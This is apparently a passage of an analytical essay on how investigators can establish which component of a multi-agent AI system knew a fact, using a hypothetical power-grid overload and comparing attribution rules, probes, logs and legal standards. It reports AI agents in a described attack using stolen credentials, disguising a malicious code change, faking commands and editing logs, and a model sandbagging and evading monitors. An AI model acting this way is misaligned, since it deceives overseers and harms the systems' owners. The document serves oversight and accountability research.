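These conditions help decide whether a state is a belief, but not whose belief it is. The philosopher David Chalmers takes up a closely related problem in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He argues that a user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, or *thread*. This entity is distinct from the abstract model, which many conversations share, and from the copy running on a particular machine. He credits it with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, terms that leave open whether the states are beliefs and desires in any deeper sense. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be sensibly interpreted as that of something with the belief.

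Congdon (2025) complains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that this account concentrates on the mechanics of the interaction and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. That may be a serious gap in an account of minds, but it matters less here because Shah and colleagues count anything a probe can find as knowledge, whether or not the system experiences anything.

A thread is close to what the grid example calls an instance. The table compares the instance, the weights and the persona in version E and some variations on it. In the third row, the restriction on the line is years old and appeared in a public report that was in the training data.

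| Where the limit is | Weights | Subagent's instance | Subagent's persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the subagent's context, but the character has not seen it | Lack it | Has it | Lacks it |
| In the subagent's context, and the character has seen it but denies it | Lack it | Has it | Has it and hides it |
| Only in the training data | Have it | Has it, if something in the context calls it up | Lacks it, if the prompt says so |
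| Only in the planner's context | Lack it | Lacks it | Lacks it |

The weights are a poor place to look for knowledge of facts specific to one evening. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a deployed model normally keeps its weights fixed, and that what it learns from a prompt lasts only as long as the run. The weights therefore cannot contain a notice that someone issued this morning. Crediting the weights with whatever any of their current runs has in context would not solve the problem, because the subagent would then count as knowing the limit if an engineer at an unrelated company had pasted the notice into a conversation with the same model.

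The last row of the table is version A. If the planner and the subagent run on the same weights, they will probably interpret a maintenance notice in the same way, but that doesn't help if one of them never received it. Shared weights make a difference only in the third row, where both have the old restriction in their weights and both may fail to mention it. A model may not use a fact in its weights until the context calls for it. Marks and colleagues describe a model that Berglund and others trained on statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German, with no examples of Pangolin doing so. When a prompt told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German.

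Ordinary talk of belief fits the persona most easily. Marks and colleagues consider it sensible to discuss what Linda, David or the Assistant believes, but find it more questionable to attribute beliefs to the network. However, the persona has a serious defect as the bearer of knowledge for the knowledge criterion, because it has no fixed boundary. The planner and the subagent could both play a character with the same name and job, and that character would have the limit in one context but not in the other. We would then have to say which context we meant, and so would be attributing the knowledge to an instance rather than to the persona.

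The other defect is that a developer writes the persona. If only the character's knowledge counted, the developer could turn a knowing harm into an innocent one by adding "you have seen nothing but the schedule" to the prompt. A group can exploit Gilbert's account of group belief in much the same way, by refusing to accept bad news. An actor who knows his gun is loaded and fires it at a colleague can't defend himself by saying that his character thought it was empty.

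How closely a language model resembles an actor is unsettled. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. On one, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. On the other, the network is more like an operating system running a simulation, and the only person is the one being simulated. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona explains. If the operating-system view is right, there is no actor to blame for the shot, but the line is real on either view. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* observes that once a dialogue agent can affect the world, for example by sending email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look moot.

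That leaves the instance as the best candidate for version E, as long as we don't judge it only by its usual behaviour. The subagent denied having the limit and acted as though it had none, so it seems to have had no quasi-belief that the limit was 60. But if researchers began its reply with "The line's current limit is" and it regularly finished with "60 MW", that would be behaviour too. An interpreter who counts such responses may credit the instance with a belief, even if someone interpreting only the original conversation would not.

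### What if the network never uses the limit?

The strongest reason for doubting that the subagent knew is that the probe may have detected something the network never uses. Herrmann and Levinstein explain that each layer of these networks passes information from earlier words to later ones. If the maintenance notice is in the context, the activations will almost inevitably contain some trace of "60". Recovering that trace with a probe may show little more than that the notice was there.

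Mallen and colleagues' results show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to how much the model uses what the probe finds. Two of their methods, logistic regression and one based on the difference between average activations, did almost equally well on Bob's hard questions, recovering 68% and 69% of the gap. But when the researchers intervened on the activations, what the second method had found affected the models' output far more. An investigator who compared only the two probes' accuracy would have missed this difference.

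A probe for "60" can show that the network has the line's limit, but not that it has compared the 80 MW load with that limit. Without that comparison, it doesn't know that the load will burn out the line. The same problem arises in version C, but here it is inside a single component. A probe for the conclusion that this load exceeds this limit would be far better evidence that the subagent foresaw the damage.

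Suppose researchers now apply the test of use to the order itself. They alter the subagent's activations so that the limit reads 100 instead of 60, and it still sends 80 MW. This one decision would not show whether the subagent didn't know the limit or knew it and was indifferent to it, because the planner in version A might well fail the test in the same way. The planner had the limit in front of it and ordered 80 MW regardless, so changing the limit to 100 would make no difference to its order either.

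The test should cover more than one decision, because Herrmann and Levinstein require only that the network *tends* to use the state, and a belief can meet that condition without shaping every action. The researchers could keep the subagent's context, remove the instruction to play the control-room assistant, and ask whether 80 MW is safe. If the network answers no, and the same alteration changes its answer to yes, then the network can use the limit as it would use a belief, and the role kept the limit out of the earlier decision. If the network never uses the limit for any question or task, the state fails the condition, and the network has the limit only as a plain search index has an unread notice.

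In that second case, calling the accident misalignment seems wrong, although it would still qualify under a literal reading of the probe clause. The harm would be a mistake, and the remedy would be to pass the limit to something that can act on it.

The first case is harder. The stricter meaning of "reason" requires a factor to help produce the output. The limit does not meet that requirement, since the subagent would have sent 80 MW either way, but the role does. The instruction to act as someone who had seen only the schedule was present in the system and shaped the output, and a network that could tell 80 MW was unsafe could in principle have predicted the result of following that instruction. So even the stricter meaning gives some support for calling version E misalignment. On that reading, the role was the intrinsic reason and the limit made the harm foreseeable. If the developer wrote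 the role without considering what else the subagent would have in its context, much of the fault is the developer's. Better data would not have prevented the accident, because the subagent already had the data and was following an instruction to act as if it did not.

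## How can an investigator establish which component knew?

In all five versions of the grid example, the subagent sends 80 MW and the line burns out. Because the damage is the same each time, an investigator needs other evidence to work out which component had which fact. Four kinds can help, listed roughly from strongest to weakest: the text in a component's context, the reasoning it wrote, what it then did, and what a probe detects in its activations. Each settles some questions better than others.

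### What was in the context

The context is most useful as evidence when the fact is missing from it. If the 60 MW limit is not in the text the dispatch subagent received, and the maintenance notice is too recent to have been in the training data, the subagent could at most have guessed the limit. The investigator can establish this without interpreting anything the model wrote.

If the limit does appear, this shows only that the subagent had access to it, since a model can leave most of a long text unused. By the evening of July 9, a listing of the top level of the message board in the Hugging Face attack was 14 megabytes, roughly the length of twenty novels. Wijk and colleagues therefore counted an agent as having read a message only if it did something non-trivial with that message.

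That is a sensible standard for tracing influence, but it can miss knowledge. An agent might read a warning, disregard it, and leave no sign of having read it. The knowledge criterion especially needs to catch such cases.

### What the component wrote

Written reasoning can show more than access to a fact. If the subagent wrote that the limit was 60 and that it would send 80 anyway, it had the fact and had concluded that 80 would exceed the limit before it acted.

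Wijk and colleagues had some reason to trust the reasoning they read. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, but a search of all the transcripts found no evidence that any planned to falsify their reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, which may have left the agents unconcerned about a scorer reading them, but the investigators were not sure this was the reason.

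The absence of a fact from a model's chain of thought is much weaker evidence, and recent models have weakened it further. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

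These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra can conceal its reasoning inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The risk would still apply in the grid example, because comparing 80 with 60 takes hardly any reasoning. A model could make the comparison without writing it down, and its chain of thought would then look the same as if it had never seen the limit.

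OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section measuring "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section to emphasise that it measures only the metagaming that models put into words. A count of agents that recognised they were doing harm has the same limitation, because it can miss agents that recognised the harm but didn't write that down.

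### What it did, and what a probe adds

An action can reveal that a component knew a fact if the action would make little sense without that knowledge. During the Hugging Face attack, an agent using stolen credentials submitted a malicious draft change to a private code repository and described it as temporary network diagnostics. An agent that expected the owners to welcome the change would have had no need to disguise it. But models also write bland descriptions out of habit, so the description is better evidence when the agent's reasoning also suggests it knew the owners would object.

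The order for 80 MW is less informative because, as in version E, the subagent could have sent it either without knowing the limit or without caring about it. An investigator could learn more by restoring the subagent's context from just before the order, making a copy with the limit changed from 60 to 100, and running both versions many times. If the subagent sometimes lowers the load or asks a question when the limit is 60, but never when it is 100, then it can use the number. If it always sends 80, the investigator still can't tell whether it didn't know or didn't care.

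Some actions happen automatically, without a decision by the component. Wijk and colleagues traced one message to a background program that an agent had left running and that posted to the board whenever a particular file utility ran. The message appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The agent knew what it had set up, but it may not have known about the event the message reported.

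A probe comes last because its results need the most interpretation. As in version E, finding the number 60 may show only that the notice was in the context.

Probing and re-running also require access to the model itself. After the attack on another company, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved and withdrew researchers' access to it. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, so for nearly all of these agents they had to rely on the transcripts and the message board. OpenAI's precaution was understandable, but it made it harder to establish what the model knew.

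### Asking a model which agent failed

No investigator can read thousands of long transcripts closely, so researchers have tried to automate part of the work. In *failure attribution*, a model receives the record of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the step where the run decisively went wrong. Zhang and colleagues introduced a benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failures by teams of agents, and human experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. The records include the agents' outputs but not their inputs.

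Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that this omission matters a great deal. They judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, includes the full input to every step. It has 220 failures from two teams of agents and one single agent with separate modules for functions such as planning and tool use. The table gives the results for a method in which a model searches the record and gradually reaches a conclusion.

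| Record available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Without the description of the task and system | 57% | 23% |
| Without the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Letting the method re-run the system from a suspect step raised the scores only to 67% and 33%. The models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are no longer the strongest, and newer ones may do better. But part of the difficulty comes from the question itself. When human experts first labelled the cases independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

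Missing input records hinder an investigation even more when the question is what a component knew. A record of outputs would show that the dispatch subagent sent 80 MW, but not whether its input included the maintenance notice at the time.

A different approach is to ask the agents that did the work. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had each agent in a failed system review its own behaviour and then vote privately on the cause. They tested this on 121 of the Who&When cases and on two systems with faults they had planted, one for robot-assisted rehabilitation and one for financial trading. The agents' combined vote beat a single outside model in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points.

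The advantage came from the agents working independently. When they read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other did not restore the lost accuracy. An investigator who questions a system's components should therefore do so separately.

### The agent responsible may not be the one that knew

The correct answers in these benchmarks depend on rules about responsibility. Chen and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a later agent assigned to catch such errors misses it. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until that agent missed the error.

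In version A of the grid example, the planner knows both the limit and the load and orders 80 MW anyway. Suppose the developer had added a verifier to approve every load, and the verifier approved this one because it had never received the maintenance notice. Chen and colleagues' rule would probably attribute the failure to the verifier, even though the planner knew about the danger and the verifier did not. The rule makes sense for helping developers repair systems, and the verifier does need repair. But a developer who treated the result as a finding about which component knew would keep using a planner that knowingly burns out power lines.

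*VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual order of the task. A model first checks whether a particular type of error, such as a departure from the task's requirements, occurred anywhere in the run, and only then identifies the agent responsible. This helps with errors that are visible only by comparing several agents' logs. The model can also report that the evidence is insufficient or that the error's effect on the outcome is unclear, instead of naming an agent.

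Once the model has accepted that an error occurred, however, it has to choose from a list of the agents. In version C, one component had the limit, another had the load, and nothing compared them, so the list may not contain a correct name. The method that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues use suits such a case better, because the agents can also blame software, hardware or a person, or decline to blame any component.

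None of these labels indicates whether the responsible agent could have foreseen the failure. An agent that overlooked a message and one that deliberately ignored it could receive the same label, so a method could score perfectly without being able to identify the component that knew. TraceElephant's records would support a better test because they include the inputs. Researchers could add one label for whether the relevant fact was in the agent's context at the decisive step and another for whether the agent mentioned it.

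### What 1,300 transcripts could establish

These difficulties combined in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but the investigators say the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another made up several differences between two sets of transcripts.

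The analysis agents were especially weak on questions about knowledge, because they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The first to review the disguised code change did not say explicitly that the change was malicious and deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since the other agents had approved the change and, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have too.

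GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, so to some extent the model was assessing its own conduct. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Even working out which agent was which took time. The investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages was a project phase, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The board did not verify who sent each message. On July 13, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an unwanted response. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, although at least one appears to have trusted a signature without checking it.

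The investigators had to trace messages back to the transcripts to attribute them reliably. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. That was only possible with the final set of transcripts. The first 285 or so, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

Some agents also lost part of their own history when the software environment around them reset. A reset erased the latest part of an agent's transcript and returned its memory to an earlier state, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent wrote that it saw messages it had posted but did not remember sending. Those messages are evidence of what it knew before the reset, but they would mislead an investigator about its knowledge afterwards. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3% to 4%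 of what the agents did after finding the board.

The agents had deliberately altered parts of other transcripts. At least 96, or about 7%, contain faked commands. In one, the agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded result is "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but their search missed some of the tampering, and a more skilful fake would have been harder to detect.

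This technique weakens the evidence of what the agents did more than the evidence of what they knew. An agent could use it to run one command while appearing to run another, but could not use it to see a result that the transcript left out. The transcript also showed the setup. An investigator can therefore still rely fairly well on a transcript to establish what an agent had read, but has more reason to doubt whether a recorded command really ran.

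### What a log would have to record

For the grid system, the most important record would be the exact text that each component received at every step, including any summary that had replaced earlier text. Chen and colleagues collected such records without changing the agents, using a small program between the agents and the language model that captured every request and response. The retrieval step's log should also contain each query, the passages returned and a list of the documents in the store at the time. The investigator could then tell whether the maintenance notice was missing from the store, as in version D, or was there but the search missed it.

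Each action also needs a recorded time. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but none for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time. When they tested the method against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. In the grid example, one minute could determine whether the survey subagent's report reached the planner before or after the dispatch subagent acted. The log should also identify each message's sender in a way that other components cannot imitate, and record which components received the message.

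The components must not be able to change the log. Agents in the Hugging Face attack often edited the logs they found inside their own containers, although one recognised that these were "Not source of truth". These edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators used, which came from a separate mechanism. To detect faked commands, an investigator also needs to compare the transcript with an independent record from the machine that runs the commands.

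Legal requirements may encourage some of this. As Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act requires logging and traceability for high-risk systems. A log of only the system's final outputs would be of little use in establishing which component knew.

Developers should also preserve the exact version of the model and let investigators run it under secure conditions. Feeding the recorded text through the same weights would closely reproduce the model's activations, so developers would not need to store them from every run. An investigator could then probe the activations for the conclusion that 80 exceeds 60, or change the limit and see whether the order changes, even if the subagent had written nothing about either number.

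## Which rule for whose knowledge counts gives defensible verdicts?

With a complete log, an investigator can work out which component had the 60 MW limit and when. But whether the AI system knowingly burned out the line also depends on whose knowledge counts as the system's, and there are at least seven candidate rules for deciding that.

| Rule | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|
| Actor rule | The component that carried out the harmful action |
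| Chooser rule | The component that decided on the action |
| Any-component rule | Any single component |
| Pooling rule | All the components together, including whatever follows from their combined facts |
| Channels rule | All the components together, but only for facts that the system's normal channels should have brought to the actor in time |
| Whole-system rule | The AI system as a whole, including every factor it could in principle predict |
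| Developer rule | The people who built the system |

Shah and colleagues' rule is the whole-system rule, if by "AI system" they mean the entire assembly. Some of the other rules have counterparts in law. *Meridian* comes close to the chooser rule, and the First Circuit applied a version of the pooling rule to a bank.

The channels rule is already part of commercial law. Under the New York State Senate's *Notice; Knowledge* (2014), a section of the state's commercial code, an organisation's knowledge of a fact takes effect for a transaction when the fact reaches the individual conducting it or, if earlier, when it would have reached that person had the organisation exercised due diligence. An organisation exercises due diligence if it maintains "reasonable routines" for passing on significant information and reasonably complies with them. Employees have to pass on a fact only if this is part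 of their regular duties, or if they have reason to know about the transaction and that the fact would materially affect it.

### Verdicts on the five versions

In the table, a component counts as knowing of the overload if it has both the limit and the load and can compare them. The retrieval step in version B is a language model, and nobody at the developer knew about the lower limit.

| Rule | A: planner knows and gives the order | B: retrieval step knows and is silent | C: limit and load stay apart | D: no component has the limit | E: persona denies the limit |
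|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment if the network can use the limit |
| Chooser | Misalignment | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment if the network can use the limit |
| Any component | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake | Mistake | Misalignment if the network can use the limit |
| Pooling | Misalignment | Misalignment | Misalignment | Mistake | Misalignment |
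| Channels | Misalignment | Misalignment | Probably misalignment | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Whole system | Misalignment | Misalignment | Disputable | Mistake | Misalignment |
| Developer | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

The actor rule makes version A a mistake because the subagent that sent the power had only the order, even though the planner had both numbers and ordered the overload.

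Under the any-component rule, version C is a mistake because no single component had both numbers, even though both were somewhere in the system. The pooling rule gives the opposite verdict because it counts what follows from the two numbers together.

The channels rule probably counts version C as misalignment too, but for a different reason. A system that sets loads without looking up the current limit lacks a reasonable routine, so the limit would count as known to whichever component set the load. So the more carelessly a developer builds a system, the more the system counts as having known. This makes little sense for the knowledge criterion, because the developer's carelessness would become evidence that the system acted against the developer's intent. It may be fair in commerce, where the organisation with the poor routines also bears the loss.

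All seven rules give the same verdict on version D, but a small change to the case would end that agreement. If the developer had connected a maintenance log that no search ever opened, the limit would count as known under the channels rule, because a reasonable routine would have opened the log.

In version E, the whole-system rule gives a verdict of misalignment because a probe can read the limit, even if the network never uses it. Under the first three rules, the verdict depends on whether the network can use the limit.

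### What would have prevented the accident?

Shah and colleagues group risks by the countermeasures those risks need, so a good rule should separate harms that need different remedies. The table considers three remedies. One is oversight of motives, which means examining why a component produced its output. Another is a safety check that compares each load with the line's current limit before the power flows.

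| Version | Oversight of motives | Better information flow | Safety check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Only if the subagent would refuse an unsafe order | Yes |
| B | Only if the retrieval step saw the danger and left it out | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | Only from a source outside the system | Only if the check has its own source for the limit |
| E | Partly, by exposing the effect of the role | No, the subagent already has the limit | Yes |

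A safety check would have worked in four of the five versions without anyone having to establish what a component knew. That is a strong reason to build one first, but it doesn't help us choose between the rules. The column on oversight of motives is the most useful for that. Shah and colleagues propose such oversight as their main remedy for misalignment, but it would do little about a missing message.

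By this test, the pooling rule and the channels rule are wrong to classify version C as misalignment, because an overseer who examined each component's motives would find nothing to correct. The developer rule goes wrong on version A, where the planner's motives are what needs attention. The chooser rule handles versions A, C and D correctly, but in version B it misses a retrieval step that deliberately withheld a warning. The any-component rule classifies that step as misaligned, but it does the same to one that never noticed the danger.

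A defender of the pooling rule could reply that oversight would have worked in version C. Shah and colleagues describe the ideal overseer as someone who knows everything the system knew, and that person would see both 60 and 80. But the overseer would be making the comparison that the system failed to make, and so would be acting as a slow safety check. Shah and colleagues say that this kind of oversight doesn't address harm that the system did not know it would cause, and give the example of an AI system that designs a new compound without realising that it has destructive properties.

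What a component knew also matters because it affects how easily people can correct it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI, Dragan (2024) discussed a coding model that has learned to get as many code changes deployed as it can. If the model knows that people don't want this, it can succeed on a large scale only by hiding what it is doing. But if it sincerely believes that they do, it has no reason to hide anything, and people will have plenty of chances to correct it. Dragan assumes that developers will also train models to ask for oversight of consequential decisions.

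Her argument favours rules that test whether any one component had the knowledge. In version A, the planner could disguise its order or lie about the line. In version C, no component can hide the overload, because none knows about it, and an ordinary audit of the messages would reveal the gap.

### Dividing knowledge to escape the verdict

Under the actor rule, a planner could avoid a finding of misalignment by giving the harmful step to a subagent that knows nothing about the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how a user could recruit an AI agent that recruits further agents, in branches that know little or nothing about one another. Each added layer separates the original instruction further from the harm, which makes intent harder to prove.

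Counting an order as an action is a good defence of the actor rule, but it turns that rule into the chooser rule, because the component examined is then the one that made the decision. In version A, that component is the planner, which had both numbers when it ordered 80 MW.

The chooser rule has a similar gap. Suppose a planner withholds the load limit from three subagents, then has two of them propose loads and the third choose between them. The third subagent chooses innocently. The rule reaches the planner only if it also covers the earlier choice to withhold the limit. An investigator who examines every choice that contributed to the accident, including the design of the cells, will find the component that divided the knowledge in order to cause the accident.

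### Clerical failures

The any-component rule has the opposite problem, because it can class an accident as misalignment. A model that summarises hundreds of documents a day may receive the maintenance notice and the load schedule and never compare them. It could have compared them, so by the table's standard it knew of the overload, and under this rule the accident is misalignment. Under Halpern and Moses's definition of knowledge, even a plain search index holding both documents would count as knowing of the overload. Shah and colleagues' overview of the four areas describes the main driver of misalignment as an AI that "is an adversary", and neither the model nor the index is one.

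The best reply is to require that the retrieval step actually compared the load with the limit, not just that it could have. If it computed that the load exceeded the limit and then wrote a summary without a warning, it gave something else priority over preventing a blackout. Even if that was only an instruction to be brief, the developer has good reason to examine how the model weighs its instructions. If it never made the comparison, the developer needs a better prompt or a separate check. The retrieval step must also have been able to warn another component, as any fair account of a duty to warn requires.

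### Conclusions that nobody drew

The pooling rule credits the system in version C with a conclusion that none of its components reached. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) offers some support for treating a group of agents as one body. It points out that when many agents share a decision, there may be no single agent that is fully responsible, and it takes company law as a model because a firm can be held liable instead of its individual employees. But a court can make a firm pay without deciding that the firm reached a particular conclusion. *Distributional AGI Safety* also says it is important to identify all the agents responsible for a harmful behaviour, so treating the group as one body would not remove the need to examine the individual agents.

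A more exact defence would count only conclusions that the system could have reached quickly and reliably. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a measure of this kind for companies that use AI to search their records. He argues that a board that could have discovered a fact in milliseconds has a weaker excuse for not knowing it than one whose archivists would have needed months. Each way of establishing a fact gets a score:

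score = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

Here *T* is the expected amount of time or another resource needed to find and check the fact, *τ* is a reference value for *T*, and *ε* is the total error rate from retrieving the fact, generating an answer from it and verifying that answer. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each one. The company's score for a fact is that of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if the score reaches a threshold that depends on what is at stake.

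Suppose the grid system could look up the limit and compare it with the load in 3 seconds, and the reference time is 60 seconds. The search misses the notice 10% of the time, the model misstates it 2% of the time, and the verification fails 1% of the time. The score is 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.99 / 1.05, or about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.8, the system in version C counts as having known of the overload. If the search missed the notice 40% of the time, the score would fall to about 0.55, and the system would not count as having known.

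The calculation shows how easily the system could have found out, which helps in deciding whether its developer was careless. But it gives the same answer whether or not the system ran the search, so it still credits version C with a conclusion that nobody drew. It also lets a developer reduce what a system "knows" by giving it a worse search tool. Perrier suggests that refusing to run an easy query could be evidence of wilful blindness, but in version C only the developer is in a position to refuse.

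### Where does the system end?

The whole-system rule needs a boundary, and many current systems don't have an obvious one. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI agent improve its internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's network service, some small open-source models and the family's Alexa. The small models consult MeshBoost, an outside service that maps networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Arbel and colleagues show that there are several reasonable answers to how many AI actors this story involves.

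Suppose MeshBoost's records showed who owned the network, but no other part of the arrangement had this information. The verdict then depends on whether MeshBoost counts as part of the system, even though the agents and their messages are the same either way. If it does, the system knew who owned the network, and the intrusion was misalignment. If MeshBoost is instead part of the system's surroundings, the missing fact is like the funeral in Shah and colleagues' example, and the intrusion was a mistake.

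One reply is to draw the boundary around whatever one developer deploys and can change. This would work for the grid system, but a developer could then move knowledge outside the system by buying its retrieval service from another company. Arbel and colleagues propose a different boundary, the *A-corp*, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the entity's secure digital certificate. This would help a court trace an action to an owner and penalise the right group of AI systems. It would not settle who knew what, because a certificate shows only who had authority to act.

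The chooser rule largely avoids this problem because an investigator needs only the context of the component that made a particular choice, regardless of where the system's boundary is drawn.

### The developer's knowledge

The developer rule, which counts only the developer's knowledge, is easy to apply and may be the right rule for a court. But under this rule, the knowledge criterion compares what the developer knew with what the developer wanted. A system would count as misaligned only if the developer knew it would cause harm, did not want the harm and released the system anyway.

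The rule would also hide the difference between versions A and C. A developer told that both accidents were mistakes would not learn that one of its planners will knowingly burn out a power line. Investigators can also examine what the developer knew, as they should for OpenAI's decision to restart its tests, without using the answer to judge the agents.

### Judging each choice

The chooser rule, with two changes, is the most defensible of the seven. It should apply to every choice that contributed to the harm, including a choice to stay silent, and it should require that the component that made the choice had worked out that the harm would follow. An accident is then misalignment if some component foresaw the harm and either went ahead or withheld a warning that would probably have prevented it.

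Under this rule, version A is misalignment unless the planner expected the subagent to reduce the load and so did not foresee an overload. Version B depends on whether the retrieval step noticed that 80 exceeds 60. Versions C and D are mistakes. Version E depends on whether the subagent worked out the overload while playing its role. If the role kept it from making the comparison, the remedy is to rewrite the role, and examining the subagent's motives further would achieve little.

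This rule is narrower than Shah and colleagues' notion of knowledge, and too narrow to replace it entirely. Their biased lending model has no foresight of harm, but they still have good reason to call it misaligned. In that case, however, the harmful factor operates inside the component that produces the output. A developer can keep treating such cases as misalignment and require foresight only where a fact was somewhere in the system but did not produce the harmful output.

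The more serious objection is that foresight is hard to prove, so a rule that requires it gives the benefit of the doubt to models that conceal their reasoning. An investigator who can't tell whether a model foresaw the harm should say so. The developer can still monitor a suspect planner more closely while also repairing the flow of information.

### Objective standards

Some legal scholars would avoid the question by not relying on an AI system's state of mind. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) starts from the claim that current AI agents lack intentions of the human kind. If a law punishes only intended harm, a company could escape it by using an AI agent instead of an employee. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to apply *objective standards*, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

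They also explain why the law sometimes asks what a person actually thought. A speaker who could be punished for an innocent remark might stay silent, so American courts require proof of a guilty state of mind in some speech cases. An AI program has no liberty of its own to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit won't silence it.

Ayres and Balkin propose presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and requiring reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use it. When a language model accuses a real person of invented crimes, for example, they would treat the model like a badly designed product. They would ask whether its designers had chosen the training material carefully, tested the model and added reasonable filters, not whether the model knew that the claims were false.

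For the grid system, the presumption about foreseeable consequences would again require a court to decide whose information counts, because the overload was foreseeable to the planner in version A but only to someone with both numbers in version C. The duty of care avoids this problem. A reasonable developer would not let a system set loads without checking the current limit, and this standard applies in versions A, B, C and E, whatever each component knew. In version D, the verdict depends on whether the developer should have found another source for the limit.

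That result is good for the people left without power. It is less useful to engineers, because all four versions get the same verdict even though the planner in version A will do harm knowingly. A duty of care also doesn't cover every accident. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that harm can arise even when every component operates within its specification, which makes such harm a poor fit for product-liability claims based on a defective component. A court could find a defect in the overall design if one company builds the whole assembly, but there may be no overall design to judge if the components belong to several companies.

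Other proposals keep something like a state of mind but infer it from behaviour. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and formed their own strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use an AI's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight and its safety features as a stand-in for care. They then map how the people and AI systems involved influenced one another, so that a court can trace the harm to the people responsible.

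They illustrate the need for this with a user who asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates a team of ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the bots, and the user's request was too general to show that the user knew about the copying. Mukherjee and Chang's method makes foresight easier to observe, but an investigator using it would still have to ask whether CreatorBot or a ScraperBot predicted the infringement, and decide whose foresight counts.

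### Broader classes of failure

Another option is to use a category that covers both mistakes and misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes both reliability failures and loss of control as malfunctions. Errors that spread from a lead agent to its subagents, or between subagents, count as reliability failures. The report says evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

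All five versions of the grid example are malfunctions, so classifying them does not require deciding who knew. But the malfunction category is too broad to guide repairs, and its subcategories draw the line between cases in a different place than the knowledge criterion does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents in July, so the attack does not meet that definition. It would apparently count as a reliability problem, along with invented facts and poor medical advice, even though hundreds of agents took part and many recognised that they had no permission.

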